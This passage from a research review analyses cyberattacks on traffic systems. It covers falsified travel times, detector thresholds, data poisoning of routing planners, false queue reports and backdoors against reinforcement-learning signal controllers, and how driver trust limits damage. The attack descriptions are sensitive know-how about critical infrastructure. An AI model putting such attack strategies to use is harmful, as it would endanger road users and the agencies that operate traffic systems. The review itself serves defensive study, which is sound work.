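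These tests also do not show whether the detector's strategy is an equilibrium, in which no attack could do better against the detector than the trained one. The trained attack beat two simple rules, but that is far from enough to establish an equilibrium, and the study does not report training new attackers against the finished detector. The 38% is therefore an estimate of the worst case on Sioux Falls, and a stronger attacker could exceed it.

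### How much normal traffic varies

Attacks are easy to detect if normal traffic hardly changes from one run to the next, since any unusual travel time then points to an attack. The 2026 study reports that the number of vehicles on each trip varies randomly by ±0.05%. Read literally, that is at most a quarter of a vehicle in a group of 500.

The 0.05% figure is probably a mistake. In 2024, Eghtesad and colleagues varied the numbers by 5% and listed this as 0.05 in their table of settings, so someone may have added a percent sign to the same setting. The anomaly detector's results also suggest a mistake. If traffic were almost identical in every run, even a small false delay should have stood out, yet this detector did clearly worse than the trained one on two of the three networks. These results are not conclusive, however, because drivers' random route choices may also make traffic vary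 between runs.

Eghtesad and colleagues compared 64 runs of each policy and found p = 0.0002 for every difference, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce one as large. But if runs of the same policy barely vary, even a trivial advantage passes this test, so the size of the differences is more informative than the p-value.

Even a variation of 5% is small for road traffic. If the numbers of vehicles making different trips vary independently, the variations partly cancel out. Traffic on an edge that carries vehicles from 25 equally large groups then varies by about 5%/√25, or 1%. On an edge at capacity that takes ten minutes to cross when empty, 1% more traffic adds only about four seconds. On real roads, accidents, rain and football matches cause much larger changes. The simulation includes none of these, so its results do not show whether the detector could tell an attack from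 an ordinary accident.

### Setting thresholds at traffic signals

*Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* treats false alarms as a central problem. Its attacker takes over a limited number of traffic signals and changes their timing. The game has three stages. The operator first sets the sensitivity of the detector at every junction, the attacker then chooses an attack with full knowledge of those settings, and after detection the operator retimes the signals that still work. The operator's loss is

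(added congestion before detection × time to detection) + (congestion remaining after retiming × time until repair) + (number of false alarms × cost of investigating one)

A more sensitive detector detects attacks sooner but raises more false alarms. The attacker moves second and sees the settings, so the operator looks for the single configuration with the smallest worst-case loss instead of using a mixed strategy.

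The study measured the trade-off in a detailed simulation of one junction. After training on a month of normal traffic, the anomaly detector took about an hour to notice an attack that changed 4.4% of the signal schedule, and it raised no false alarms in a second month of normal traffic. This result is encouraging, but the simulated traffic arrived at the same average rate all day, and the alarm threshold was the one at which false alarms disappeared in that same test month. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, a month without false alarms is compatible with a true rate of up to about three a month, which could mean 300 investigations a month for an agency with 100 signals.

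At this junction, attacks that changed more of the schedule were easier to detect but still blocked more vehicles in total before the alarm, so the attacker gained nothing from stealth. This matters for the 2026 game, which relies on the risk of detection instead of a budget to keep perturbations small. That risk favors small perturbations only if the detector reacts quickly enough to larger ones.

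The study then used these measurements in a game on many small random road grids, where the attacker could take over two signals. Setting each detector's threshold separately led to much smaller losses than using one threshold everywhere. It caused slightly more false alarms but greatly reduced the damage from attacks, presumably because detectors were more sensitive at the junctions where an attack would do most harm.

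The study predicted the attacker's response with a greedy search that adds one signal at a time. On small networks, the resulting damage differed from that found by exhaustive search by at most 5%. This comparison gives some idea of how far the approximate best response falls short of the true one, and the 2026 study has no such comparison. But exhaustive search is possible only because the attacker picks a few signals from a short list.

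### Checking some roads with trusted sensors

All these detectors must infer from the data alone whether the data are false. An operator could instead measure traffic independently on some roads, for example with drones. *Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing* (Yu, Thorpe and colleagues, 2024) works out where to measure when there are too few sensors for the whole network.

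The planner assigns routes to vehicles to minimize total travel cost. It has a list of possible attacks but no direct information about which one is under way. The method first calculates the best routes under each attack and groups attacks with similar best routes, since the planner doesn't need to tell those apart. It then places sensors where they best distinguish between the groups. On roads with sensors, the planner uses the true traffic. On other roads, it weights the possible attacks by how well they fit the sensor readings.

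Yu and colleagues tested this on the Anaheim network, dividing its 914 edges into 27 areas by postal code. Each of the 27 possible attacks inflates the reported traffic in one area. Sensors in five areas were enough to bring the travel cost close to its optimum, but sensors in five randomly chosen areas could lead to a much higher cost.

The test was easy in two ways. The planner had only eight routes across two origin-destination pairs, so attacks in most of the 27 areas did not change the best routes. The false reports also added an average of thirty times an edge's capacity, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the capacity, so a rule that rejects physically impossible traffic would catch them without any sensors.

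The attacks in this model do not adapt, either. An attacker who knew which five areas had sensors would falsify data elsewhere or invent an attack not on the list. Yu and colleagues chose fixed attack types because they consider planning for the worst case too conservative. An operator with mobile sensors could respond to an adaptive attacker as in the two-road game, by moving the sensors at random with probabilities that reflect how much damage an attack in each area would do.

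### Limiting sudden changes in route advice

A navigation service can also reduce the damage by changing its advice more slowly, which doesn't require detecting anything. Yang and colleagues tested two ways to slow the changes, with 40 simulated users on a road network shaped like the one in Sioux Falls. Without an attack, one road was expected to carry 12 genuine users. An attacker who understood the service could raise this to 20 with fewer than 35 fake trips.

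In the first defence, each user receives the new recommendation with probability one half and otherwise keeps the old one. This halved the effect of the attack, as expected. If half of the users keep the old recommendation, the expected number on the target road rises from 12 to 16 instead of 20. A lower probability would protect users better but leave more of them with outdated advice.

The second defence limits how far a recommendation can move from the one given under normal conditions. The service recommends each route with a certain probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the new probabilities and q₁, q₂ and so on are the old ones, the new recommendation must satisfy

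p₁ × ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ × ln(p₂/q₂) + … ≤ T

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. T is a trust score that measures how much change a user accepts. Suppose the service normally splits users evenly between two routes. Changing the split to 65% and 35% gives a divergence of 0.046, and changing it to 80% and 20% gives 0.193. With T = 0.05, the service could make the first change but not the second, whether the reason was an attack or a real jam.

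This limit reduced the effect of the attack more than random updating did, both on individual roads and across the network. However, if a route's old probability is zero, the formula becomes infinite for any new probability above zero, so the service can never recommend that route, whatever the trust score. The tests do not cover this drawback. If an accident affected all the usual routes, the service could not send drivers on a detour that nobody normally uses. A real service would need an exception, which an attacker could try to trigger with false reports.

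Yang and colleagues measure the effect of an attack by how much traffic changes on each road, whether it rises or falls. Under their resilience paradox, an attack accidentally speeds up traffic, so a defence that reduces the change would also reduce the benefit. Their results therefore show that slower updates keep traffic closer to its normal pattern, but do not show how much those updates reduce delay. The attacker also seems to use the fake trips that work best against an unprotected service. An attacker who knew about the random updates could aim for twice the change, but would need more fake trips.

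### Attacking a defender that is still learning

The 2026 detector finishes learning before the contest used to evaluate it. A defender that keeps learning while in use has another weakness, because the attacker can influence what it learns. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues, December 2025) demonstrated this on an abstract network of three connected assets, such as servers. At each step, the attacker can attack one asset and the defender can protect one.

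The defender uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries others. The attacker has access to this learning rule and observes every action, so it can calculate the defender's estimates. From these it can also work out how likely the defender is to protect each asset next, and how each possible attack would change the estimates. It could then, for example, leave an asset alone until the defender's estimates no longer favor protecting it.

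This attacker did considerably better than one that used ordinary Q-learning. It also beat an attacker that had the same information but always chose the best immediate attack, so part of its advantage came from planning several steps ahead. Its lead over the ordinary Q-learning attacker shrank when the defender acted more randomly. Arslantas and colleagues describe this as reduced vulnerability, but the attacker's own reward went up, because the randomness that made the defender harder to exploit also made it worse at defending.

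The experiment assumes that the attacker knows the learning rule exactly and sees everything the defender does. It also has only eight combinations of compromised and intact assets. No one appears to have repeated it with a traffic detector. The weakness is still relevant to roads because normal traffic changes with the seasons and with every new road, so operators will have to retrain their detectors periodically. If the new training data come from live reports, an attacker could add small false delays for weeks until the detector treats them as normal. Retraining on independently measured traffic would make this harder.

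## Attacks on traffic signals that learn or adapt

False travel times cause delay only if some drivers act on them, whereas a misled traffic signal changes the real capacity of the roads it controls. The capacity of an edge that ends at a signal is roughly

capacity = (vehicles per hour that could cross if the light stayed green) × (share of time the light is green)

Suppose 1,800 vehicles per hour could leave a road under a permanent green light, and the light is green half the time. The road's capacity is 900 vehicles per hour, which is enough for a demand of 700. If false data cut the green share to 35%, capacity falls to 630 and the queue grows by 70 vehicles every hour. Route guidance reports the longer travel time correctly, so a detector that looks for false travel times would miss the attack.

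The attack does the most damage when it holds a green light for a road where nobody is waiting. Moving green time between two roads that both have queues is not always harmful, because shorter waits on one road offset some of the added delay on the other.

### How a learned controller sets the lights

A fixed-time signal repeats the same schedule regardless of traffic. Actuated signals extend a green light when sensors detect more vehicles, and adaptive systems adjust their timing using live data. A learned controller is a reinforcement-learning agent that chooses a junction's signal phases, which are sets of movements that can safely have a green light together. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, note that cities have hardly deployed such controllers, so the evidence on attacking them comes from simulations.

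The controller that Saleh and colleagues attacked picks one of eight phases according to the length of each queue and how long its first vehicle has waited. A change of phase costs three seconds of yellow light out of the ten seconds until the next decision. The reward in training was

(fall in waiting time)/200 + (fall in queue length)/40

with waiting times in seconds and both quantities added up over the lanes. If the waiting times fall by 50 seconds in total and the queues by 8 vehicles, the reward is 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45.

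The controller stopped learning after 100,000 decisions. Every report it received in training was accurate, so it never learned to recognize false ones. It therefore responds to a report of 20 waiting vehicles in a lane as if all 20 were there.

### False queues at a junction in Cologne

Saleh and colleagues simulated a real junction in Cologne, Germany, and repeated each test with eight random variations of the traffic. Their attacker exaggerates the queues it reports on one approach road. The learned version first learns to predict the controller's choices, then uses those predictions to choose its false reports. They compared the learned version with two attackers that know nothing about the controller. One always exaggerates as much as its budget allows, and the other exaggerates by random amounts.

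| Attack on the learned controller | Average wait, up to 10 false vehicles per lane | Average wait, up to 20 false vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Random exaggeration | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Learned attacker that sees one road | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Learned attacker that sees all roads | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Largest exaggeration allowed | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

The waits grow because the controller gives the attacker's road too much green time. That road's green share rose from 46% without an attack to 66% with the smaller budget and 72% with the larger one. The larger budget therefore left at most 28% for the traffic that has to cross the road's path. The signal also changed phase less often, which cut the time spent on yellow from 25% to 13%, but the average wait was still five times as long.

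Almost all the delay fell on the other roads. With the smaller budget, the average wait on them rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the wait on the attacker's own road fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. A driver who wanted only to get through faster would gain half a second. Random exaggeration would help that driver more, since it cut the wait on the attacker's road to 1.1 seconds. A selfish attack makes more sense on a road that normally has a long wait.

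The damage varied little with how busy the junction was. With the larger budget, the attack added 22 seconds to the average wait in normal traffic, and 18 seconds when Saleh and colleagues either reduced or increased traffic by 20%.

The effect depended more on the particular controller. Saleh and colleagues trained five more controllers in the same way from different random starting points. Attacks with the smaller budget raised their average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, and the worst-affected one reached 13.3 seconds. The controller used for the table reached 15.4 seconds, so it was unusually easy to mislead.

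### Access matters more than skill

The attacker that always exaggerates the queue as much as possible did at least as well as the learned one. An attacker at this junction can only increase the reported queue, so there is little to learn. Full access to the controller's internal parameters barely helped. In a separate comparison with the smaller budget, an attacker with that access raised the average wait to 17.0 seconds, compared with 16.4 for the learned attacker without it.

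Saleh and colleagues think random exaggeration does less damage because it spreads the budget instead of concentrating it. A simpler explanation is that it adds fewer false vehicles. If the random amounts are spread evenly between zero and the limit, an attacker with a limit of 20 adds an average of 10 vehicles per lane. That attacker's result of 16.2 seconds is close to the 17.5 seconds of an attacker who always adds 10. The number of false vehicles seems to matter more than how well the attacker times them.

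The learned attacker's one advantage is that it falsified only 77% of the reports, while the simple rule falsified all of them. That might make it harder to detect, but the experiment included no detector.

Keeping the controller's design secret would therefore do little to protect the junction. Its safety depends on who can send reports and on how many vehicles one sender can claim. Encryption alone does not limit either, because an attacker may have obtained valid credentials.

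Earlier work on a whole network suggests the same. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) simulated 493 vehicles on a network based on Monaco, with learned controllers at 30 junctions. Thirty of the vehicles cooperated to shorten their own trips, and each could claim to be up to ten vehicles.

The 30 vehicles waited 15.3 seconds on average when they reported honestly, 1.15 seconds with a learned strategy, and 1.95 seconds when each claimed to be ten vehicles at every signal. Always claiming to be ten vehicles therefore achieved 94% of the learned strategy's reduction in waiting time. The learned strategy probably did better because two colluding vehicles on crossing roads need opposite phases, so exaggerating both queues gets neither through faster. Each vehicle also gained less as the group grew, which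 is consistent with this explanation.

The other drivers lost far more time than the group gained. Their average wait rose from 25.3 to 40.9 seconds under the learned strategy. Over whole trips, the 30 colluding vehicles saved about 14 seconds each, or seven minutes in total, while the other 463 lost about 16 seconds each, or more than two hours.

Qu and colleagues suggest updating the controllers frequently, because the colluding vehicles needed about 1,000 training runs, which could take a year or more on real roads. Frequent updates would hinder an attacker who has to learn how the controller responds, but would do little against drivers who always claim to be ten vehicles, since they have nothing to relearn.

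Adaptive signals that do not learn can also be attacked. In *Reinforcement Learning based Cyberattack Model for Adaptive Traffic Signal Controller*, Irfan, Rahman and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a controller that follows a fixed rule, giving the green light to the traffic with the longest average wait. The attacker could add up to two fake vehicles at each step. Average waits were below ten seconds without an attack and rose sharply with one. The paper presents its results mostly as graphs. They did not test a simple rule, such as adding fake vehicles at a constant rate, so the experiment does not show that the attacker needed to learn.

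Irfan and colleagues did address a flaw in earlier simulations. A fake vehicle consists only of radio messages, but a traffic simulator inserts it as a car, so real cars queue behind it. They removed each fake vehicle from the simulation once it braked sharply. An earlier attack model without this correction produced longer waits, probably in part because simulated drivers were stuck behind fake vehicles. *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (2020) deals with a related problem by counting only the waiting times of real vehicles, so the fake vehicles' own waits do not inflate the measured damage.

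An attacker who can influence the training of a learned signal may plant a backdoor, a hidden response that stays inactive until a particular input triggers it. Signals that follow a fixed schedule do not have this weakness. In *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (2023), the trigger is an unusual way of driving. The vehicle is real and its reports can be accurate, so a check for false data would not detect the attack.

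### Falling back to a fixed plan

At the Cologne junction, an operator who suspected false data would have lengthened the average wait by ignoring live reports and running the signal on a fixed-time plan. Vehicles waited 38.9 seconds on average under such a plan with no attack, compared with 28.4 seconds under the most damaging attack in the table. Switching to the plan would have added more than ten seconds to the average wait during that attack, and more than 33 seconds if the alarm was false.

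Saleh and colleagues also tested an attacker that had full access to the controller and could raise or lower every reported value on all four roads. With the smaller budget, it raised the average wait to 56.4 seconds, well above the wait under the fixed plan. So the fixed plan would be the better choice if an attacker had taken over the whole reporting system, but not if the attacker could only exaggerate the queues reported for one road.

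The average delay also does not show which drivers wait longest. The attack puts nearly all the delay on three of the four roads, and Saleh and colleagues do not break down the fixed plan's delay by road. Some drivers might have been better off under the fixed plan even though the average driver was not. An operator might also accept a longer average wait to keep one road from getting too little green time, for example if ambulances use it.

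The comparison may also make the learned controller look better than it is, because its average wait without an attack is about a seventh of the fixed plan's. Other simulations of Cologne show a smaller gap or the opposite result. Nguyen and colleagues tested four learning methods on a corridor and on a larger region of the city, in normal traffic and with two random lane-blocking incidents per run.

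| Network and traffic | Travel time, fixed plan | Travel time, best learned controller | Travel time, worst learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, normal | 76 s | 88 s | 115 s |
| Corridor, with incidents | 117 s | 127 s | 190 s |
| Region, normal | 115 s | 86 s | 111 s |
| Region, with incidents | 129 s | 102 s | 178 s |

In the corridor, the fixed plan beat all four learned controllers, even without incidents. The figures for the learned controllers are averages over their best stretch of training, so if anything they are too favourable. An operator of junctions like these would lose nothing by falling back to the fixed plan, and might prefer to use it all the time. In the wider region, all four learned controllers did better than the fixed plan in normal traffic, and three of them did better during incidents.

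Stern and Kiani (2026), in *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, provide more evidence in favour of fixed plans. They simulated four junctions in Hennepin County, Minnesota, with traffic data from the county. Their attacker added a random number of false vehicles to the counts, averaging between one and five depending on the strength of the attack. Without an attack, the learned controllers left fewer vehicles standing than a fixed plan. The learned controllers performed worse as the false counts grew, but the fixed plan was unaffected because it uses no live data.

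This does not directly contradict the Cologne result. Stern and Kiani present their results as graphs and do not state how strong an attack must be before the fixed plan becomes the better choice. Their controllers also learned from only 2,000 decisions each, a fiftieth as many as the one in Cologne, which may have made them easier to mislead. But Stern and Kiani also point out that engineers can calculate a limit on how much bad data will degrade traditional actuated signals. Nobody can yet give such a guarantee for a learned controller, so an operator cannot know in advance that an attack will stay as mild as the ones in Cologne.

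Fixed-time signals are immune to false live data. Stern calls them "bulletproof when it comes to cybersecurity" in *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, a news story from CCAT, the research centre that funded the work. But their timing plans are usually calculated from traffic counts, and *Vulnerability of Fixed-Time Control of Signalized Intersections to Cyber-Tampering* examines what happens if an attacker has falsified those counts.

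The plan in that study gives each movement just enough green time for the measured traffic. Suppose 32 vehicles could make a turn in each period if the light stayed green, and 8 arrive. The plan keeps the light green for that turn for a quarter of each period. If tampered sensors report only 4 vehicles, the turn may get only an eighth, and the queue grows by 4 vehicles every period.

The study applied this to a real network of 15 junctions carrying about 15,000 vehicles per hour. Falsifying about 21 sensors, a fifth of the total, left the signals unable to serve up to 4,000 vehicles per hour. This result is close to a worst case, partly because the plan includes no spare green time. Still, a fixed plan is a safe fallback only if its traffic counts come from before the attack or from sensors the attacker could not reach.

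### Damage and noticeability

An operator with an independent measure of waiting times would easily notice the attack in Cologne, because it roughly tripled the average wait even with the smaller budget. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to cause less disruption. *Noticeability Versus Impact in Traffic Signal Tampering* calculates this trade-off for an attacker who changes the signal timings directly. For each number of changes, it finds the greatest possible loss in the number of vehicles that get through. If the loss rises steeply from the start, a few well-chosen changes can do serious damage.

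The study tested four invented networks with 4 to 23 junctions. In light traffic, the loss rose faster on a network with 16 junctions than on one with 4 in the same area. Attacks that lasted 20 minutes did more damage than those that lasted 10. The shape of the trade-off hardly changed with the amount of traffic, so lighter traffic outside the rush hour may protect a network less than expected.

These results probably exaggerate what a few changes can do on real streets. The simulated signals start out perfectly timed for the traffic, so no change can improve them, whereas an attacker who alters an ordinary timing plan could accidentally improve it. The study also measures how noticeable an attack is by counting changes to the signals, but a driver would be more likely to notice one light that stayed red for five minutes than many small adjustments.

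An operator may have to detect such changes without seeing the messages between signals. According to *Explainable Machine Learning for Cyberattack Identification from Traffic Flows* (2025), some signals communicate over public mobile networks, so the road agency cannot always inspect these messages. The study used a simulated city to train neural networks to recognise compromised signals from traffic flows alone. This approach can detect an attack only after it has disturbed traffic, which favours an attacker who makes only small changes.

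### Learned signals after a disruption

A learned controller reacts to changes in traffic, which helps when the changes are real. *Traffic Signal Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning Toward Enhanced Resilience* trained controllers to help a network recover after events such as floods reduce road capacity. On the Sioux Falls network, the controllers improved resilience after severe disruptions by 23.8 to 69.2% compared with three conventional ways of setting signals.

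These percentages measure the reduction in accumulated loss. At each stage of the recovery, the researchers compare the network's performance with its normal level and add up the gaps. Performance 20% below normal for ten days adds up to the same loss as performance 10% below normal for twenty days. HEP Journals' *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption* (2026), a press release about the study, gives the individual comparisons for disruptions that removed 75% of the capacity of selected roads.

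| Conventional method | Reduction in loss, junctions with three roads | Reduction in loss, junctions with five roads |
|---|---|---|
| Green time balances how full the roads are | 49.6% | 23.8% |
| Green time follows road capacity | 69.2% | 32.1% |
| Fixed plan | 65.6% | 67.0% |

In both cases, the learned controller cut the accumulated loss by about two thirds compared with a fixed plan. Its advantage over the other methods varied much more. On the larger Anaheim network, it cut the loss by 51.7% relative to a fixed plan.

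In the five-road case, controllers rewarded for minimising accumulated loss ended up with about 15% less of it than controllers rewarded only for minimising travel cost. The simulated drivers changed their routes and departure times between rounds, which most attack simulations leave out. But a round is one cycle of driver learning, not a calendar day, so the study does not show how many days a real city would save.

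Nguyen and colleagues report less encouraging results. In their tests, the place, timing and severity of incidents varied from run to run. In many cases, controllers trained only in normal traffic handled incidents better than controllers trained with them. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the controllers trained with incidents had adapted too closely to the particular ones they had seen. On an artificial grid, the average travel time under one controller rose from about 150 to nearly 400 seconds when incidents began.

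All of these recovery experiments give the controller accurate data. A flood that closes roads may also disable sensors, and an attacker could add false queues while the network is recovering, but neither recovery study tests such a combination. The two studies also don't test learned signals against false route guidance. Accurate queue data might help there, since drivers who follow false directions form real queues, and the controller could give those queues more green time.

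## How drivers and automated vehicles respond to false guidance

False guidance causes delay only if vehicles follow it. In the 2024 simulation by Eghtesad and colleagues, every driver takes the route that looks fastest according to the falsified times. In the group's 2026 version, drivers don't always follow those times, but bad trips don't make them rely on the times any less. Real drivers may ignore an alert or stop believing an app that has misled them.

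### Stated intentions and actual detours

Waniek and colleagues surveyed 3,301 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw a text message that reported an accident on a road and advised drivers to use other routes. On a scale from 0 to 10, 89% rated their likelihood of following the advice 6 or higher. In a survey of 1,000 people about a "road closed" sign, 97% gave a rating of 6 or higher. A message about a one-day sale was less persuasive, and 50% gave it a rating of 6 or higher.

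These answers are weak evidence of how many drivers would divert. A rating of 6 out of 10 doesn't show whether someone would take the detour, and participants gave up nothing by agreeing. The message also left out how long the detour would take. Waniek and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to over-report what they would do, so they simulated a wide range of follow-through rates instead of relying on the survey.

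*Driver response to variable message sign information in London* (Bonsall, Hounsell and colleagues, 2002) used questionnaires to predict how many drivers would divert in response to electronic road signs, then surveyed drivers after a sign had displayed a real message. Only a third of the drivers had seen the message, and the number who diverted was a fifth of the prediction. If the prediction assumed that everyone would see the sign, those who saw it diverted at about 60% of the predicted rate, and most of the gap arose because drivers didn't notice the message.

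However, there is no standard ratio between the number of drivers who say they would divert and the number who do. In another British city, where the signs were new, about as many drivers diverted as the questionnaires had predicted. Bonsall and colleagues suggest that London had weakened its signs by also using them to announce disruptions on future dates. In Southampton, according to *Evaluating the effects of variable message signs in an urban network*, drivers understood the signs well, but few of those who kept travel diaries diverted because of them. If the London ratio applied to the text-message survey, the 89% would fall to about 18%.

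Drivers also respond to what they experience on the road. *Understanding and Modeling Drivers' Diversion Behavior during Congestion* (Shapouri, Fuller and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 20 million GPS trips in Sydney. Drivers were more likely to divert when they had lost more time per kilometre of congestion, and less likely when they could expect the alternative to take longer. Drivers who receive a false alert about a clear road have no such delay to confirm it.

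Drivers may obey navigation apps more than signs or text messages, because an app changes the route on the screen and the driver has to act to refuse it. But compliance is hard to measure from trip records. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) assumes that travellers who reject a recommendation take a default route, and points out that nobody can tell whether they complied when the recommended route is the default. Suppose an app recommends a driver's usual road on nine trips out of ten, and the driver takes that road every time. The records would show 90% compliance, even though the driver has never followed a detour.

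The reach of a false message also limits how many people follow it. *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* simulates false notifications that people can forward to each other. The first messages went to 10 to 30% of the population, and 3.2 to 26.8% of the population eventually followed them. The highest compliance rates in traffic simulations therefore require a channel that reaches nearly every driver.

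A false message can do harm even if it diverts few drivers. *A Risk Based Approach to Intelligent Transportation Systems Security*, a dissertation on forged electronic road signs, concludes that drivers who see one tend to change speed and become distracted as well as change route.

### Follow-through in the Chicago simulation

Waniek and colleagues simulated a day of traffic in Chicago with more than 5 million rides, which lasted about 23 minutes on average. Because finding the most disruptive set of edges is computationally hard, they chose ten target edges with a simple rule based on the map. A randomly chosen share of drivers avoided all ten edges for 24 hours, while the others kept their usual routes.

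When 25% of drivers followed the false information, about 1,100 rides took at least an hour longer than normal. When 75% followed it, about 29,300 did, which is still less than 0.6% of all rides. Tripling the share of followers therefore produced about 27 times as many of these delays. A likely reason is that the roads around the targets can absorb some extra traffic, but once they are full, each further vehicle joins a queue.

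When half of drivers followed the false warning, 9.28% of drivers had a slower trip and 7.33% had a faster one. When the attack targeted ten random edges instead, the shares were almost equal, at 5.49% slower and 5.57% faster. Waniek and colleagues attribute the faster trips to Braess's paradox, but there are simpler explanations. Drivers who ignore the warning may find their usual road emptier than normal. Drivers in this model also choose the shortest route by distance, not time, so a detour can be faster by chance.

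The model probably exaggerates the longest delays because its drivers do not react to congestion. They join a queue on the detour even if a parallel road is empty, and nobody corrects the false information all day. Waniek and colleagues accepted this simplification because updating the routes every minute would require more than 100 million route calculations per simulated day.

### Why damage can grow with the square of compliance

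A small example shows why the damage can rise faster than the number of drivers who obey. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two identical roads, each of which takes 10 + x/50 minutes with x drivers on it. With 500 on each road, every trip takes 20 minutes and total travel time is 20,000 minutes. If false guidance moves m drivers from one road to the other, the total becomes

(500 + m) × (20 + m/50) + (500 − m) × (20 − m/50) = 20,000 + m²/25

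Misleading 100 drivers adds 400 minutes to total travel time, and misleading 200 adds 1,600. The first driver to switch loses almost nothing, because the two roads take equally long at first. Each later driver joins a road that is already slower and delays more people there.

Ka and Ukkusuri prove a similar result for two identical roads where drivers choose partly at random. For a weak attack, the number of drivers who switch is proportional to their compliance, so

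added share of total travel time ≈ K × (average compliance)² × g²

Here K depends on the roads and on how sensitive drivers are to differences in travel time, and g, the intensity of the attack, is the fraction by which it shortens a route's displayed travel time. The average compliance covers all drivers, weighted by their sensitivity. A mixed population is therefore no safer than a uniform one with the same average compliance.

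The rule depends on the roads being identical, because an even split then minimises total travel time and any change increases it. In the earlier example of a main road and a side road, the first drivers to divert reduced the total. Still, the rule roughly matches Ka and Ukkusuri's simulations of Sioux Falls with fixed trust, where doubling the intensity from 0.5 to 1 raised the added travel time from 15.9% to 65.3%, a factor of 4.1.

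### A model in which trust changes

Most attack simulations cover a few hours. Ka and Ukkusuri simulated 200 days, with an attack from day 51 to day 100, so that drivers could learn from bad guidance. After each day, drivers update how long they think each route takes:

new estimate = 0.7 × old estimate + 0.3 × [(1 − r) × real time + r × displayed time]

The model has three groups. Each group's reliance r is its maximum reliance multiplied by its current trust, which lies between 0 and 1. Drivers who have lost all trust learn only from real travel times.

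| Group | Share of vehicles | Maximum reliance | Time differences it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected and automated vehicles | 10% | 0.9 | None |
| Drivers who rely on an app | 60% | 0.7 | Up to 200 s |
| Drivers who rely on experience | 30% | 0.3 | Up to 400 s |

Trust depends on two running scores, a for accurate days and b for inaccurate ones:

trust = a/(a + b)

Both scores, a and b, shrink by 5% a day. If the displayed times differ from the real ones by less than six minutes on average, the day adds to a. If they differ by more, the day adds five times as much to b.

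Suppose drivers who rely on an app have had accurate guidance for so long that their trust in it is 1. Ten inaccurate days in a row cut that trust to 0.23. Ten accurate days then raise it only to 0.39, and it takes about 72 accurate days to return to 0.95.

The attack makes routes through ten target edges look faster than they are. The following table gives its average effect on total travel time in Sioux Falls over the 50 days.

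| Attack intensity | Added travel time, fixed trust | Added travel time, changing trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.7 | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| 1.0 | 65.3% | 5.6% |

At an intensity of 0.3, the average error stays below six minutes, so drivers never lose trust and the damage is almost the same in both columns. At 0.7, the loss of trust reduces the damage by about 91%. The square rule helps explain this large reduction, because drivers who rely on guidance a quarter as much should suffer only about a sixteenth of the damage.

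Based on the errors on the first day of the attack, trust should start to fall at an intensity of about 0.67, but in the simulation it started to fall at about 0.5. The false travel times probably attract more drivers to the affected routes, and the resulting congestion makes the error larger.

Over the 50 days, the weak attack did slightly more damage than the full-strength one. The most damaging constant attack is probably just below the intensity at which trust starts to fall. Results with fixed and changing trust are nearly the same up to an intensity of 0.4, and by the square rule an attack at 0.4 would add about 10 or 11%, roughly twice the damage of the full-strength attack.

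The 50-day average also doesn't show when the damage occurs. Under a full-strength attack, added travel time peaked at about 54% before trust collapsed, not far below the 65.3% average with fixed trust. Losing trust therefore protects drivers against a long, obvious attack, but hardly at all against one that lasts only a day or two.

The larger Anaheim network showed a similar pattern. At an intensity of 0.7, the attack added 14.5% with fixed trust and 2.2% with changing trust. At 0.3, it added 2.9% and 1.6%, respectively, but traffic in that model fluctuates by about 1.2% anyway, so the difference between those two figures means little.

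### How realistic the trust model is

Ka and Ukkusuri describe their trust parameters as illustrative. They did not estimate the six-minute tolerance or the five-to-one weighting from observations of drivers. The general pattern is plausible, but the exact percentages depend on these choices.

A laboratory experiment gives some support for the idea of a threshold. Zhu and Savla (2022), in *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, asked 33 students to each choose among three routes 100 times. Every recommendation came with a rating based on reviews from earlier rounds. Participants followed recommendations more often when the rating was higher. Although instructed to follow in proportion to the rating, 21 of the 33 said they had followed whenever it was above a certain value, on average about 4.2 out of 5.

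However, the experiment's recommendations were honest, so it did not test false guidance. Participants also earned a bonus for making the same choices as earlier participants, not for short trips. In Ka and Ukkusuri's model, a whole group judges the guidance by one average error, so all its members begin to lose trust on the same day. In a real city, some drivers would give up on an app much sooner than others, which would make the change at an intensity of 0.5 more gradual.

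Research outside traffic supports the direction of the changes in trust. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), people who received advice from an AI system trusted it less after longer runs of bad advice that they had detected (correlation −0.28) and more after longer runs of good advice (0.32). These correlations do not show how much faster trust falls than it recovers, so the five-to-one weighting remains an assumption.

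### A larger share of automated vehicles

Automated vehicles increase the damage in this model because they rely on guidance the most and respond to any difference in estimated time. Ka and Ukkusuri varied the share of automated vehicles in traffic from 0 to 100% at an attack intensity of 0.7.

With fixed trust, the added travel time rose from 29.0% to 66.5%, a factor of 2.29. Average maximum reliance rose from 0.567 to 0.9 over the same range, so the square rule predicts a factor of (0.9/0.567)², or 2.52. With changing trust, the added travel time rose only from 2.5% to 5.3%.

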